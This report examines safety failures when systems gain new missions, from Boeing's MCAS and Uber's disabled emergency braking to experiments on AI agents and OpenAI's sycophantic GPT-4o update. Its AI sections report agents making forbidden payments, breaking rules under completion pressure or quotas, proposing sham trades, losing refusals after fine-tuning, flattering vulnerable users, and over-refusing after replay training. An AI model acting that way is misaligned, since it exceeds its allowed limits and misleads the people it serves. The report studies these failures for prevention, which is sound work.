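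The next crew took off on 29 October without that information. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157.

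The crew of the Jakarta flight recovered, which supports the argument that better-trained pilots would have prevented the crashes, but they had the help of a third pilot. Both pilots on the Lion Air flight that crashed had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500, although his first officer had only 207. Maintenance probably also contributed to at least the Lion Air crash. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the company that had rebuilt the sensor, because it had not kept proper records or shown that it had adequate equipment and staff.

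Cutting the power also left the stabiliser where it was, so pilots who had not already returned it to its proper position had to turn it back with a hand wheel. The wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and as the stabiliser moves further out of position, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the MAX training syllabus did not specifically cover this.

### What the safety assessment left out

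Boeing did not revise its safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. Its engineers analysed failures using Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. Boeing also did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function.

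For other parts of the assessment, Boeing reused its assumptions from the 737 Next Generation about how crews would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, without formally validating them for the MAX. On the MAX, such a reading could move the stabiliser as well as set off warnings, and the warnings could distract pilots from noticing the movement. Boeing never tested the full workload this would create. It also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed pilots would fully correct each movement before the next.

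The certification rules for modified aircraft focus on the change and the areas it affects. MCAS relied on data from the sensors, but adding it did not change them, which helps explain why the review missed their new importance.

Boeing did examine some combinations of failures. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered a single worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. Its engineers had already rated this case as catastrophic, so they did not update the analysis when they added MCAS. But MCAS had made a milder and much more common fault dangerous: a false reading from one sensor. Analyzing only the worst case can miss a much greater risk, because combined faults are rarer than single ones. If each fault occurs on one flight in 100,000 and the two are independent, they will occur together on only one flight in ten billion.

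The probability calculation also suited MCAS's original job better than its new one. Boeing classified a certain MCAS failure as hazardous, so its probability could not exceed one in ten million. To show that the failure met this limit, the assessment multiplied the probability of the system failing by one in a thousand, the assumed probability that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. The system could therefore fail a thousand times as often and still pass. The panel objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for selecting flight tests. The crashes point to another problem with the figure, because a false reading can trigger MCAS in ordinary flight, where an airliner spends nearly all its time.

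Nobody assessed MCAS as a complete function. Boeing spread the description and safety analyses of MCAS over several documents, many of them revisions of documents for the older aircraft. Boeing did not identify MCAS as needing a human-factors assessment, so nobody designed tests of how crews would cope with it. Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but they could not have learned its limits or which signals it used from the documents Boeing submitted. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to a Boeing unit authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office of 45 people oversaw this unit, which had about 1,500.

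The panel wrote this after the crashes, when it knew which function to examine, and hindsight makes such gaps easier to see. But the lack of analysis after Revision C does not depend on hindsight, because the revisions show what Boeing's engineers had and had not assessed. The panel is more cautious about what caused the omissions. In his covering letter, its chairman, Christopher Hart, only asks whether poor communication contributed to the failure to address the consequences of modifying software for a different scenario.

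### Cost and pilot training

Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes "tremendous financial pressure" that led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule. One design objective was that pilots of the older 737 should need only Level B training to fly the MAX. Airlines can provide this training on a computer instead of in a simulator, which saves them money and makes the aircraft easier to sell.

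This objective influenced how Boeing presented MCAS. The committee cites a June 2013 e-mail about an internal meeting on a plan to describe MCAS as part of the existing speed trim function. The plan was meant to avoid stricter certification requirements and effects on pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed with it. In early 2016, around the time of Revision D, Boeing removed the information on MCAS from the draft flight crew manual. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that there was no formal process for getting all the relevant specialists to agree to the removal.

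The FAA asked whether all the changes together might require more than Level B training. This question might have drawn attention to MCAS, but Boeing replied that FAA guidance did not require it to consider cumulative effects, and the FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

There is strong evidence, including Boeing's own correspondence, that cost influenced the training and the description of MCAS. The evidence that Boeing extended MCAS to save money is weaker, because the panel attributes the extension to stall characteristics found in flight tests, which Boeing would have had to correct somehow whatever its budget. The wish to keep the MAX close to the older 737 may still have made a software fix more attractive than a larger redesign.

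### Boeing's and the FAA's positions, and the redesign

After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The panel found that the company and the agency had followed the existing rules in treating the MAX as a modified 737 rather than a new aircraft. But it also found many instances where Boeing's development process did not meet the objectives of an industry standard that the company had chosen to follow. The House committee's staff argue that if the MAX did comply, the regulatory system must be flawed.

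The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed most of the features that made a false reading so dangerous. The new software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much. It allows only one activation each time the angle becomes too high, and it limits the stabilizer movement so that pilots can always counter it with the control column alone. The FAA also required simulator training. MCAS still operates at low speed, so extending it to low speeds did not have to be unsafe.

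### The brakes that Uber switched off

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a production Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added an experimental system. The system did all the driving on mapped routes, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car thus had a new mission, driving itself, in addition to the one Volvo had built it for.

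The Volvo came with its own software for warning the driver and braking automatically before a collision, including one with a pedestrian. Uber's system switched this software off whenever it took over from the human driver. The US safety board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), gives two reasons, on which Volvo and Uber agreed. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals. The Volvo's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent braking commands.

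The engineers had found this feature interaction in advance, unlike the one between MCAS and the sensors. They resolved it with a simple priority rule, turning Volvo's system off so that Uber's always had priority. This was dangerous because it removed functions that Uber's system lacked.

Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

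The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was going about 43 mph. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, because a false alarm could otherwise cause violent braking. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

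Removing the one-second delay would probably not have been enough. Uber capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Reaching full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds (7/5), longer than the time remaining before impact when the system recognised the emergency.

### What Volvo's brakes might have done

The estimate that the NTSB reports comes from Volvo, which simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. Volvo's system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. In the simulation, the car missed her in 17 variations because it slowed down enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

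Nobody calculated how likely each variation was, so these results do not mean that the brakes had an 85 percent chance of preventing the collision. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Volvo also had an interest in showing that its product worked. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians.

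Independent tests give the estimate some support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The board concluded that the brakes might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and that switching them off without fully replacing them had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

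In its statement of probable cause, the board attributed the crash to the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looking down for most of the last six seconds before impact. It did not name the disabled brakes. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The board listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

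Uber had also given the operator more work. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The operator was not using the tablet before the crash, so the extra work did not distract her. But a colleague in the next seat might have seen the pedestrian or noticed the operator's phone. The board says the change removed another layer of safety and made Uber's failure to check on its operators more harmful.

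Uber could therefore save money on staff, while it disabled the brakes for technical reasons. The board links both decisions to greater risk, but it does not describe automated driving as a mission that Uber added to an existing system.

Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it solved the conflict that had led it to disable Volvo's emergency braking. Its engineers moved their radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule that sets which system has priority in which circumstances. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's system drove, and each car again carried two people.

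## Experiments on AI models given new tools, targets or training

Volvo had to simulate the Tempe crash to estimate what its automatic braking system would have done if Uber had left it on. With language models, researchers can directly compare behavior with and without a change, and they have done so for new tools, new instructions and further training.

The researchers link the harm in these experiments to the new tool, target or training. But none of the agents was in service, and nobody was trying to save money, so it is an inference that the same would happen when a company adds a mission to a working product.

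### Adding a payment tool

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, asked two models to transfer money in a simulated bank. The bank's rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to avoid the limit. The models were Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, both open, meaning that anyone can download and run them. They have about 70 billion and 7 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts.

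Each model received five kinds of request under three conditions: without a tool, with a payment tool that blocked forbidden transfers, and with one that carried them out. There were 50 requests of each kind in each condition, for a total of 1,500 runs. The instructions and rules stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of runs in which a model broke the rules, either by advising someone to break them when it had no tool or by attempting or making a forbidden transfer when it had one.

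| Request | Llama 3.1, text only | Llama 3.1, with tool | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 63 | none reported | 0 |
| Calls the transfer an internal adjustment | 0 | 85 | none reported | 76 |
| Requires arithmetic | 0 | 82 | 18 | 57 |
| Claims special authority | 0 | 44 | 2 | 26 |
| Describes an emergency | 0 | 12 | 18 | 18 |

Adding the tool could only increase the number of forbidden transfers, because a model could not make any without it. Comparing what a model says with what it does is more useful. Llama 3.1 never advised breaking the rules, but with the tool it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 12 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the kind of request. It did so in most cases even when given a plain request that put no special pressure on it.

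Mistral is a less clear case, and the tool made it less safe only for some kinds of request. It followed the rules on every plain request even with the tool, and in emergencies it broke them equally often in text and in actions. Yu and colleagues write in their summary that both models complied perfectly in text, but their results show Mistral giving rule-breaking advice in up to 18 percent of cases.

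Both models did worst when the request called the transfer an internal adjustment. This label may make a forbidden payment look routine, while an emergency plea may resemble the manipulation that models learn to resist in safety training.

Yu and colleagues also warn that blocking forbidden actions can hide a model's attempts. For requests involving arithmetic, they report that Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82 percent of cases but completed one in only 41 percent. The second figure is exactly half the first, and half of the runs with the tool blocked forbidden transfers. If the 41 percent covers runs both with and without the block, the model may have attempted violations equally often in each, and the gap shows only that the block worked. Recording blocked attempts is still sensible, since a later update could remove the block.

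### How the format of tool descriptions affects refusals

Tools can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot and as an agent on the same harmful requests. It refused 58 percent of them as a chatbot and 3 percent as an agent.

Unlike a chatbot's input, an agent's input contains a description of its role, instructions for using tools, and a description of each tool. The tool descriptions usually have labelled fields for the tool's name, purpose and inputs. To find out which part mattered, Pan and colleagues added the parts one at a time and examined the numbers the model computes while processing a request. Earlier research had found a pattern in these numbers that goes with refusing. Pan's team paired 400 harmful requests with harmless versions that differed as little as possible,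 and measured how well the pattern separated the two groups.

The table gives the probability that the pattern is stronger for a randomly chosen harmful request than for a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the pattern does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two kinds of request perfectly.

| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
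| Plus role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Plus structured tool descriptions | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same, but tool descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Same, but structured descriptions with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The tool descriptions caused the largest drop in all three models. A chatbot input of about the same length scored between 0.867 and 0.916, so length was not the cause. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text restored between 51 and 78 percent of the lost separation, while keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense made little difference. The drop came mainly from the format of the descriptions, and much less from what the tools could do.

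Pan and colleagues then counteracted the effect of the structured format inside Llama 3.1 8B while it was running. Refusals rose from 5 to 47.5 percent and harmful actions fell from 95 to 45 percent, but a stronger correction made most of the output unusable. The researchers suggest that models learn during training to associate the format with taking action, but they did not test this explanation.

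The proposed remedy, SafeKeep, has the model first judge each request using plain-text tool descriptions. If it judges the request safe, the agent proceeds with the usual structured descriptions. On 176 harmful requests, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate of four models from 23.8 to 70.6 percent. Across these and an equal number of harmless requests, the share that the agents handled correctly rose from 60.9 to 79.6 percent, so SafeKeep did not just make them refuse everything.

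Some of this gain came from the extra check, since the same check with structured descriptions raised refusals to 45.0 percent, an increase that accounts for a little less than half of the total improvement. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the structured version produced more refusals than SafeKeep, 66.4 percent against 57.4, but handled fewer requests correctly overall. The explanation based on format is best supported for small open models, whose internal numbers outside researchers can examine.

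Both studies compare a model without tools to one with tools, whereas an operator usually adds a tool to a model that already has several. If the format is the main cause, an agent that already has tools may refuse only slightly less often when it gets another. Finding out would require the test that Wang and Huang proposed, in which researchers give the same model more and more tools.

### Pressure to finish a task

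Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested the very common instruction telling an agent to keep going until the task is complete. They built seven simulated organisations with staff, documents and work tools, and wrote 97 assignments, such as making a payment that still lacked a required signature. The agent could fully complete each assignment only by breaking a rule that the user had no authority to waive. To follow the rule, it had to stop before finishing and report back.

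Twelve open models did the assignments with and without pressure to finish. In the runs with pressure, the instructions told the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. There were 13,968 runs, including controls. The table shows the average percentage of runs in which an agent broke the rule.

| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure | With pressure |
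|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2 | 43.6 |
| In the user's request | 4.7 | 8.5 |

Violation rates varied far more between models than between the two conditions. When the rule was in a document and the agent was under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1.0 percent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 percent. Pressure increased violations in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and 14 of those increases were unlikely to be due to chance. The violation rate rose by about 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 5.7 to 14.4 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

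When the agents broke a rule, it was rarely because they had missed it. In 98.3 percent of the cases where agents under pressure broke a rule from a document, they had opened the relevant section before using a work tool. In 89 percent of a smaller sample, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Stating the rule in the request worked much better than leaving it in a document. An operator who adds a mission could probably benefit from repeating the old limits in the new instructions, although Lee and colleagues tested rules in the user's message, not in a system prompt.

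Pressure also nearly doubled the work in a typical run, from 22 tool calls to 41, and some of the extra violations may have happened because the agent had more chances to commit them. But half of the extra violations happened before the software first sent the agent back to work, so those reminders can explain at most half of the increase.

These rates are not estimates for ordinary office work, where most tasks do not conflict with a rule. The scoring is unusually reliable, however, because code checked whether the agent had changed something it was supposed to leave alone.

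### Performance targets

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 tasks in which an agent's performance target conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one, an agent that recruits patients for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but the database contains only 30. Twelve models did two versions of each task, one that demanded the result and one that only described what depended on it.

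Violation rates ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for xAI's Grok 4.20, and nine of the twelve models broke a rule in at least 25 percent of runs. The wording of the instructions mattered much less than the choice of model. In 473 pairs of runs, agents broke a rule 159 times when the instructions demanded the result and 139 times when they did not.

Li and colleagues did not run the tasks without a target, so their figures do not measure how many violations the targets caused. The recruitment agent would have had little reason to invite anyone ineligible without the quota, but agents also make mistakes for other reasons.

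Changing an agent's job can affect its behaviour even when its tools stay nearly the same. In two of the tasks, the agent checked whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and wrote a report. The models broke a rule in 66.7 percent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in 4.5 percent when it was to renew a research grant. There was only one task of each kind, so some other small difference between them could be responsible. Still, good behaviour in one job seems to be weak evidence of good behaviour in another that uses the same tools.

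Li and colleagues also compared nine models with their predecessors. The violation rate fell in five product lines and rose in four. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases, from 40.0 to 62.8 percent between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 and from 6.3 to 21.2 percent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. An operator who installs a newer model while adding a mission cannot assume the newer model will be safer.

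Making a target more demanding may bring no benefit. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test in which groups of agents dealt with customers and had to keep compensation below a cap of $40 per quarter. Across ten models, violations occurred in 21 of 30 simulated quarters under mild pressure and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure. The agents met their service goals in 7.3 percent of cases under both. Five extra violations in 30 could easily be chance, and the researchers changed the instructions, the dashboard and the manager's warnings together. These agents may often have overlooked the cap, unlike those that Lee and colleagues tested, because an agent explicitly acknowledged it in only one of the 48 quarters in which the group exceeded it.

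### Training for a harmless task

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of harmless work and tested them on harmless and harmful tasks before and after. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B after training in web navigation.

| Result | Before training | After training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
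| Harmless tasks completed | 2.4% (4 of 165) | 22.4% (37 of 165) | +20.0 |
| Harmful tasks completed | 23.8% (15 of 63) | 61.9% (39 of 63) | +38.1 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 31.7% (20 of 63) | 7.9% (5 of 63) | −23.8 |

The changes that Hahm and colleagues report as percentages are percentage points. The model completed about nine times as many harmless tasks as before and 2.6 times as many harmful ones.

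Part of the second increase reflects greater skill. The model completed 24 more harmful tasks but refused only 15 fewer, so the number it neither refused nor completed fell by 9. The effect of skill is clearer in two other open models, which refused more harmful tasks after web training but also completed more. GLM-4 9B's refusal rate rose from 3.2 to 4.8 percent, while its completion rate rose from 27 to 54 percent. Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate rose from 3.2 to 12.7 percent, and its completion rate from 14 to 57 percent.

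After Hahm and colleagues trained Llama to write code, it completed 66.1 percent of harmful coding tasks, up from 43.4 percent, and its refusal rate fell from 15.2 to 2.6 percent. Greater skill does not seem to explain the change, because its success rate on harmless coding tasks stayed at 71.8 percent. The same kind of training reduced refusals in two closed models, which their developers do not release for download. The refusal rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 19.9 to 3.2 percent, but OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 40 to 37 percent.

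The exact numbers are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports that what appears to be the same web-trained Llama completes 76.2 percent of harmful tasks and refuses none. The direction of the change is the same in both places.

### When harmless training weakens refusals

Training on ordinary harmless data may do very little damage to a model's safety. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained three small open models on everyday questions and answers, then had an AI judge rate their responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On one standard set of requests, the models' average ratings after training were between 1.00 and 1.13.

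In one set of experiments, training seriously damaged a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests only when two conditions were met. First, the training examples had to be harmless requests that the model would initially have refused, for instance because the wording sounded dangerous. Learning to answer them can weaken the model's general tendency to refuse. Second, the examples could not share a superficial feature that the model could learn to ignore. When they shared such a feature, the trained model complied with only 5 to 17 percent of harmful requests, although it had initially refused 64 to 100 percent of the examples. Without the feature, compliance with harmful requests rose from 11 to 69 percent as the initial refusal rate for the examples rose from 33 to 91 percent.

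Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so small differences between these figures mean little. They also counted any response without a refusal phrase as compliance, which overstates the harm. In another test, 94 percent of responses contained no such phrase, but the average rating was only 2.47.

Wang and colleagues constructed their examples deliberately, but the records of some jobs may contain similar ones. A company training a support model for pharmacists, for example, would have records of many legitimate questions about lethal doses. A filter for harmful content might not catch such examples, because the one used to check the main set in the study flagged none of them.

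The damage can also appear late in training. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3 8B while they trained it on 5,000 harmless examples. Early in training, the model's parameters moved quickly towards those of a deliberately harmful version, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. A short trial run could miss such a collapse. The researchers propose rating each training example by how strongly it pushes the parameters towards the harmful version rather than a safe one, which could identify risky examples that content filters miss.

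### Methods that preserve refusals

A company can repeat some of the safety training while the model learns its new task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared six methods for preserving safety, several of which repeat safety training in this way. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training, then taught it one of three harmless tasks. The table compares ordinary training with Dark Experience Replay, which mixes in stored harmful requests and trains the model to keep responding to them as it did before.

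| New task | Harmful compliance, ordinary training | Harmful compliance, replay | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 66.0% | 0.5% | 24.8% | 22.0% |
| Classifying film reviews | 6.2% | 0.7% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Writing code | 46.4% | 0.5% | 20.7% | 18.9% |

The 66 percent for maths seems to contradict the finding that ordinary data does little damage, possibly because the safety training differed. Alssum and colleagues did it themselves, with 10,000 examples, while Wang, Hu and colleagues started with models whose developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests, probably more thoroughly. The contrast between maths and film reviews also suggests that how dangerous data looks is a poor predictor of the damage it will do.

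Not every method worked. One method, which discourages changes to parameters important for safety, still left harmful compliance at 44.8 percent after maths training and cut the coding score to 8.5 percent.

Replay can also make a model too cautious. In a harder version of the maths test, where a tenth of the training examples were harmful, replay kept harmful compliance down to 2.3 percent. But the model refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 1.3 percent after ordinary training. With another method, which keeps the model's internal numbers close to those of the safe version, the model refused only 3.0 percent of these requests and harmful compliance was similar. But harmful compliance under this method rose to 55.6 percent when a fifth of the examples were harmful. A company that can vouch for its data might prefer this method, while one that trains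 on customers' uploads would be safer with replay.

Hahm and colleagues developed a method called PING to restore refusals in models that have already lost them. It starts each of the agent's responses with a short text that encourages the agent to refuse harmful tasks and carry out harmless ones. A program generates many candidate texts and keeps the one that best balances the two aims. PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points in web navigation and 44.6 in coding, while success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 points in each.

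Starting every response with "I can't" made the web-trained Llama refuse every harmful task, but it cut success on harmless tasks from 22.4 to 10.3 percent. Even with PING, Llama refused only 35.6 percent of harmful coding tasks. Adding a separate safety filter raised the refusal rate to 39.1 percent.

### How automated judges affect the results

Several of these studies use AI models to judge whether a response or action was harmful. In *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) show how much the scoring method can matter. They gave seven models 356 tasks with working file systems, web browsers and other tools. An AI judge assessed what each agent tried to do, and program code checked whether it had caused harm. The table gives the percentage of unsafe runs for four of the models, counting only runs in which the agent got far enough to face the risk.

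| Model | AI judge | Program code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5 | 52.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 32.6 |
| o3-mini | 72.7 | 32.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were among the three safest of the seven models by the judge's scores, but the two least safe by the code's. One likely reason is that the judge counts failed attempts, and stronger models fail less often at whatever they attempt. The judge also missed some harm. In about 15 percent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, it rated a run safe although the code had detected an unsafe result. Operators need both kinds of score to assess whether a new tool is dangerous. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not test the models without tools, so their figures do not show how much of the unsafe behaviour the tools caused.

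In 96.5 percent of runs, at least three of the four AI judges used by Li and colleagues agreed on whether a violation had occurred. This makes it less likely that one outlying judge distorted the results, but the judges could have made the same mistake, and no person verified the scores.

### Results from leading models

None of the training experiments used one of the leading models of late 2026. The evidence on tools also comes mostly from small models. When run as agents without SafeKeep, Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini refused about 40 percent of harmful requests, compared with 5 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 11 percent for Qwen3 8B. But Pan and colleagues did not test these models as chatbots, so it is unclear whether tools made them less likely to refuse.

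Some of the stronger models tested with targets showed no violations. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, broke one in only 1.3 percent of runs. But the runs covered just 40 different tasks, so Claude Opus 4.7 could still break a rule on almost 9 percent of such tasks.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which six AI agents run farms, roasting companies and shops for 90 days, each trying to earn as much profit as possible. When the researchers gave the two roasting companies a revenue target as well, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed sham trades that would inflate both companies' sales. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted.

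The simulation's accounting rules remove most of the profit from sham trades, so the agents had little reason to make them until they were given a revenue target. A model can refuse sham trades and still do well in business. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which refused them, earned the highest profit of the eight models that Sugiura and colleagues tested without the revenue target. A sham trade needs two willing companies, so a test that paired GPT-6 Astra only with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would have recorded Astra's proposals but no completed sham trades.

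## Records of AI products changed after release

In April 2025, OpenAI added an objective to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The chatbot had about 500 million weekly users, according to a company estimate cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). The model became noticeably more *sycophantic*, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should not have. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its 2 May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is the fullest account of what went wrong.

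### The added reward signal

OpenAI first fine-tunes its chat models on examples of good answers, then trains them by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, though such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how ChatGPT uses memory of a user's earlier conversations and added more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the effect of its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, much as the delivery bonus weakened the effect of the survey drone's unchanged risk penalty.

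Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Sycophancy may have appeared only when the changes' effects added up, much as a power supply might support any two of three functions but not all three at once.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and writes only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect, and it did not explain how newer data would contribute. The direct test would be to retrain the model without one or more of the changes. OpenAI does not report trying every combination of the three, which would take eight versions.

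The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's post does not list the system prompt among the causes, although the company changed it first when trying to limit the damage. If McLaughlin is right, the release combined new training with a faulty system prompt, and users' complaints do not show how much each contributed.

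### Why the reviews did not stop it

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model before launch. Unlike Boeing, which never assessed MCAS as a complete function, OpenAI examined the combined result, but it did not measure the behaviour that had changed.

The offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of test questions, covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Their results generally looked good, including on tests of behaviour. OpenAI later concluded that the evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

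The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. They also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI had tests for invented facts and deception too, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. No launch test tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

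Expert testers talked at length with the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while but had not told the testers to look for it, and some testers were more worried about tone and style.

Finally, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, by which of two answers people prefer, and by patterns of use. These partly measure the same kind of approval that training had just begun to reward, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-up ratings would tend to do well whether or not its answers were better. The good result was therefore weak evidence of quality. OpenAI says only that the trial lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

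OpenAI then launched the update despite the testers' misgivings because trial users had responded well, and it later described this as the wrong call. The right choice was less clear in April than it is now, because the testers' remarks were vague and a company that held back every update that felt odd to someone would release very few. But asking the testers for examples would have taken little effort, and collecting them might have made the flattery obvious.

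Georgetown Law also cites departures from OpenAI's safety teams and a Financial Times report, published about two weeks before the launch, that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. These could help explain why nobody had built a sycophancy test. But Georgetown Law gives no direct evidence that the cuts affected this update, and OpenAI does not mention a shortage of time.

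### The withdrawal and the promises

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognized the problem from early use and feedback. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o that took about 24 hours.

The saved copy allowed the old model to be restored quickly, but it could not undo answers that people had already read. In one reported case, a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Georgetown Law collected several such reports, which show that the model could give such answers but not how often it did. It also describes more serious cases, including a death, as examples of the dangers of sycophancy, but does not link them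 to the April update.

In a post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the trial results look good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In a shorter post a few days earlier, it had promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts. The 2 May post does not make clear whether thumbs ratings would remain a reward signal.

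According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July 2025 OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. Outsiders could see that the company had restored the earlier model, but they could not tell whether the new launch process would have stopped the April update.

GPT-4o was already in service when OpenAI gave it the new objective. OpenAI wanted to improve the product rather than cut costs, and the company itself links the harm to the added signal in combination with the other changes.

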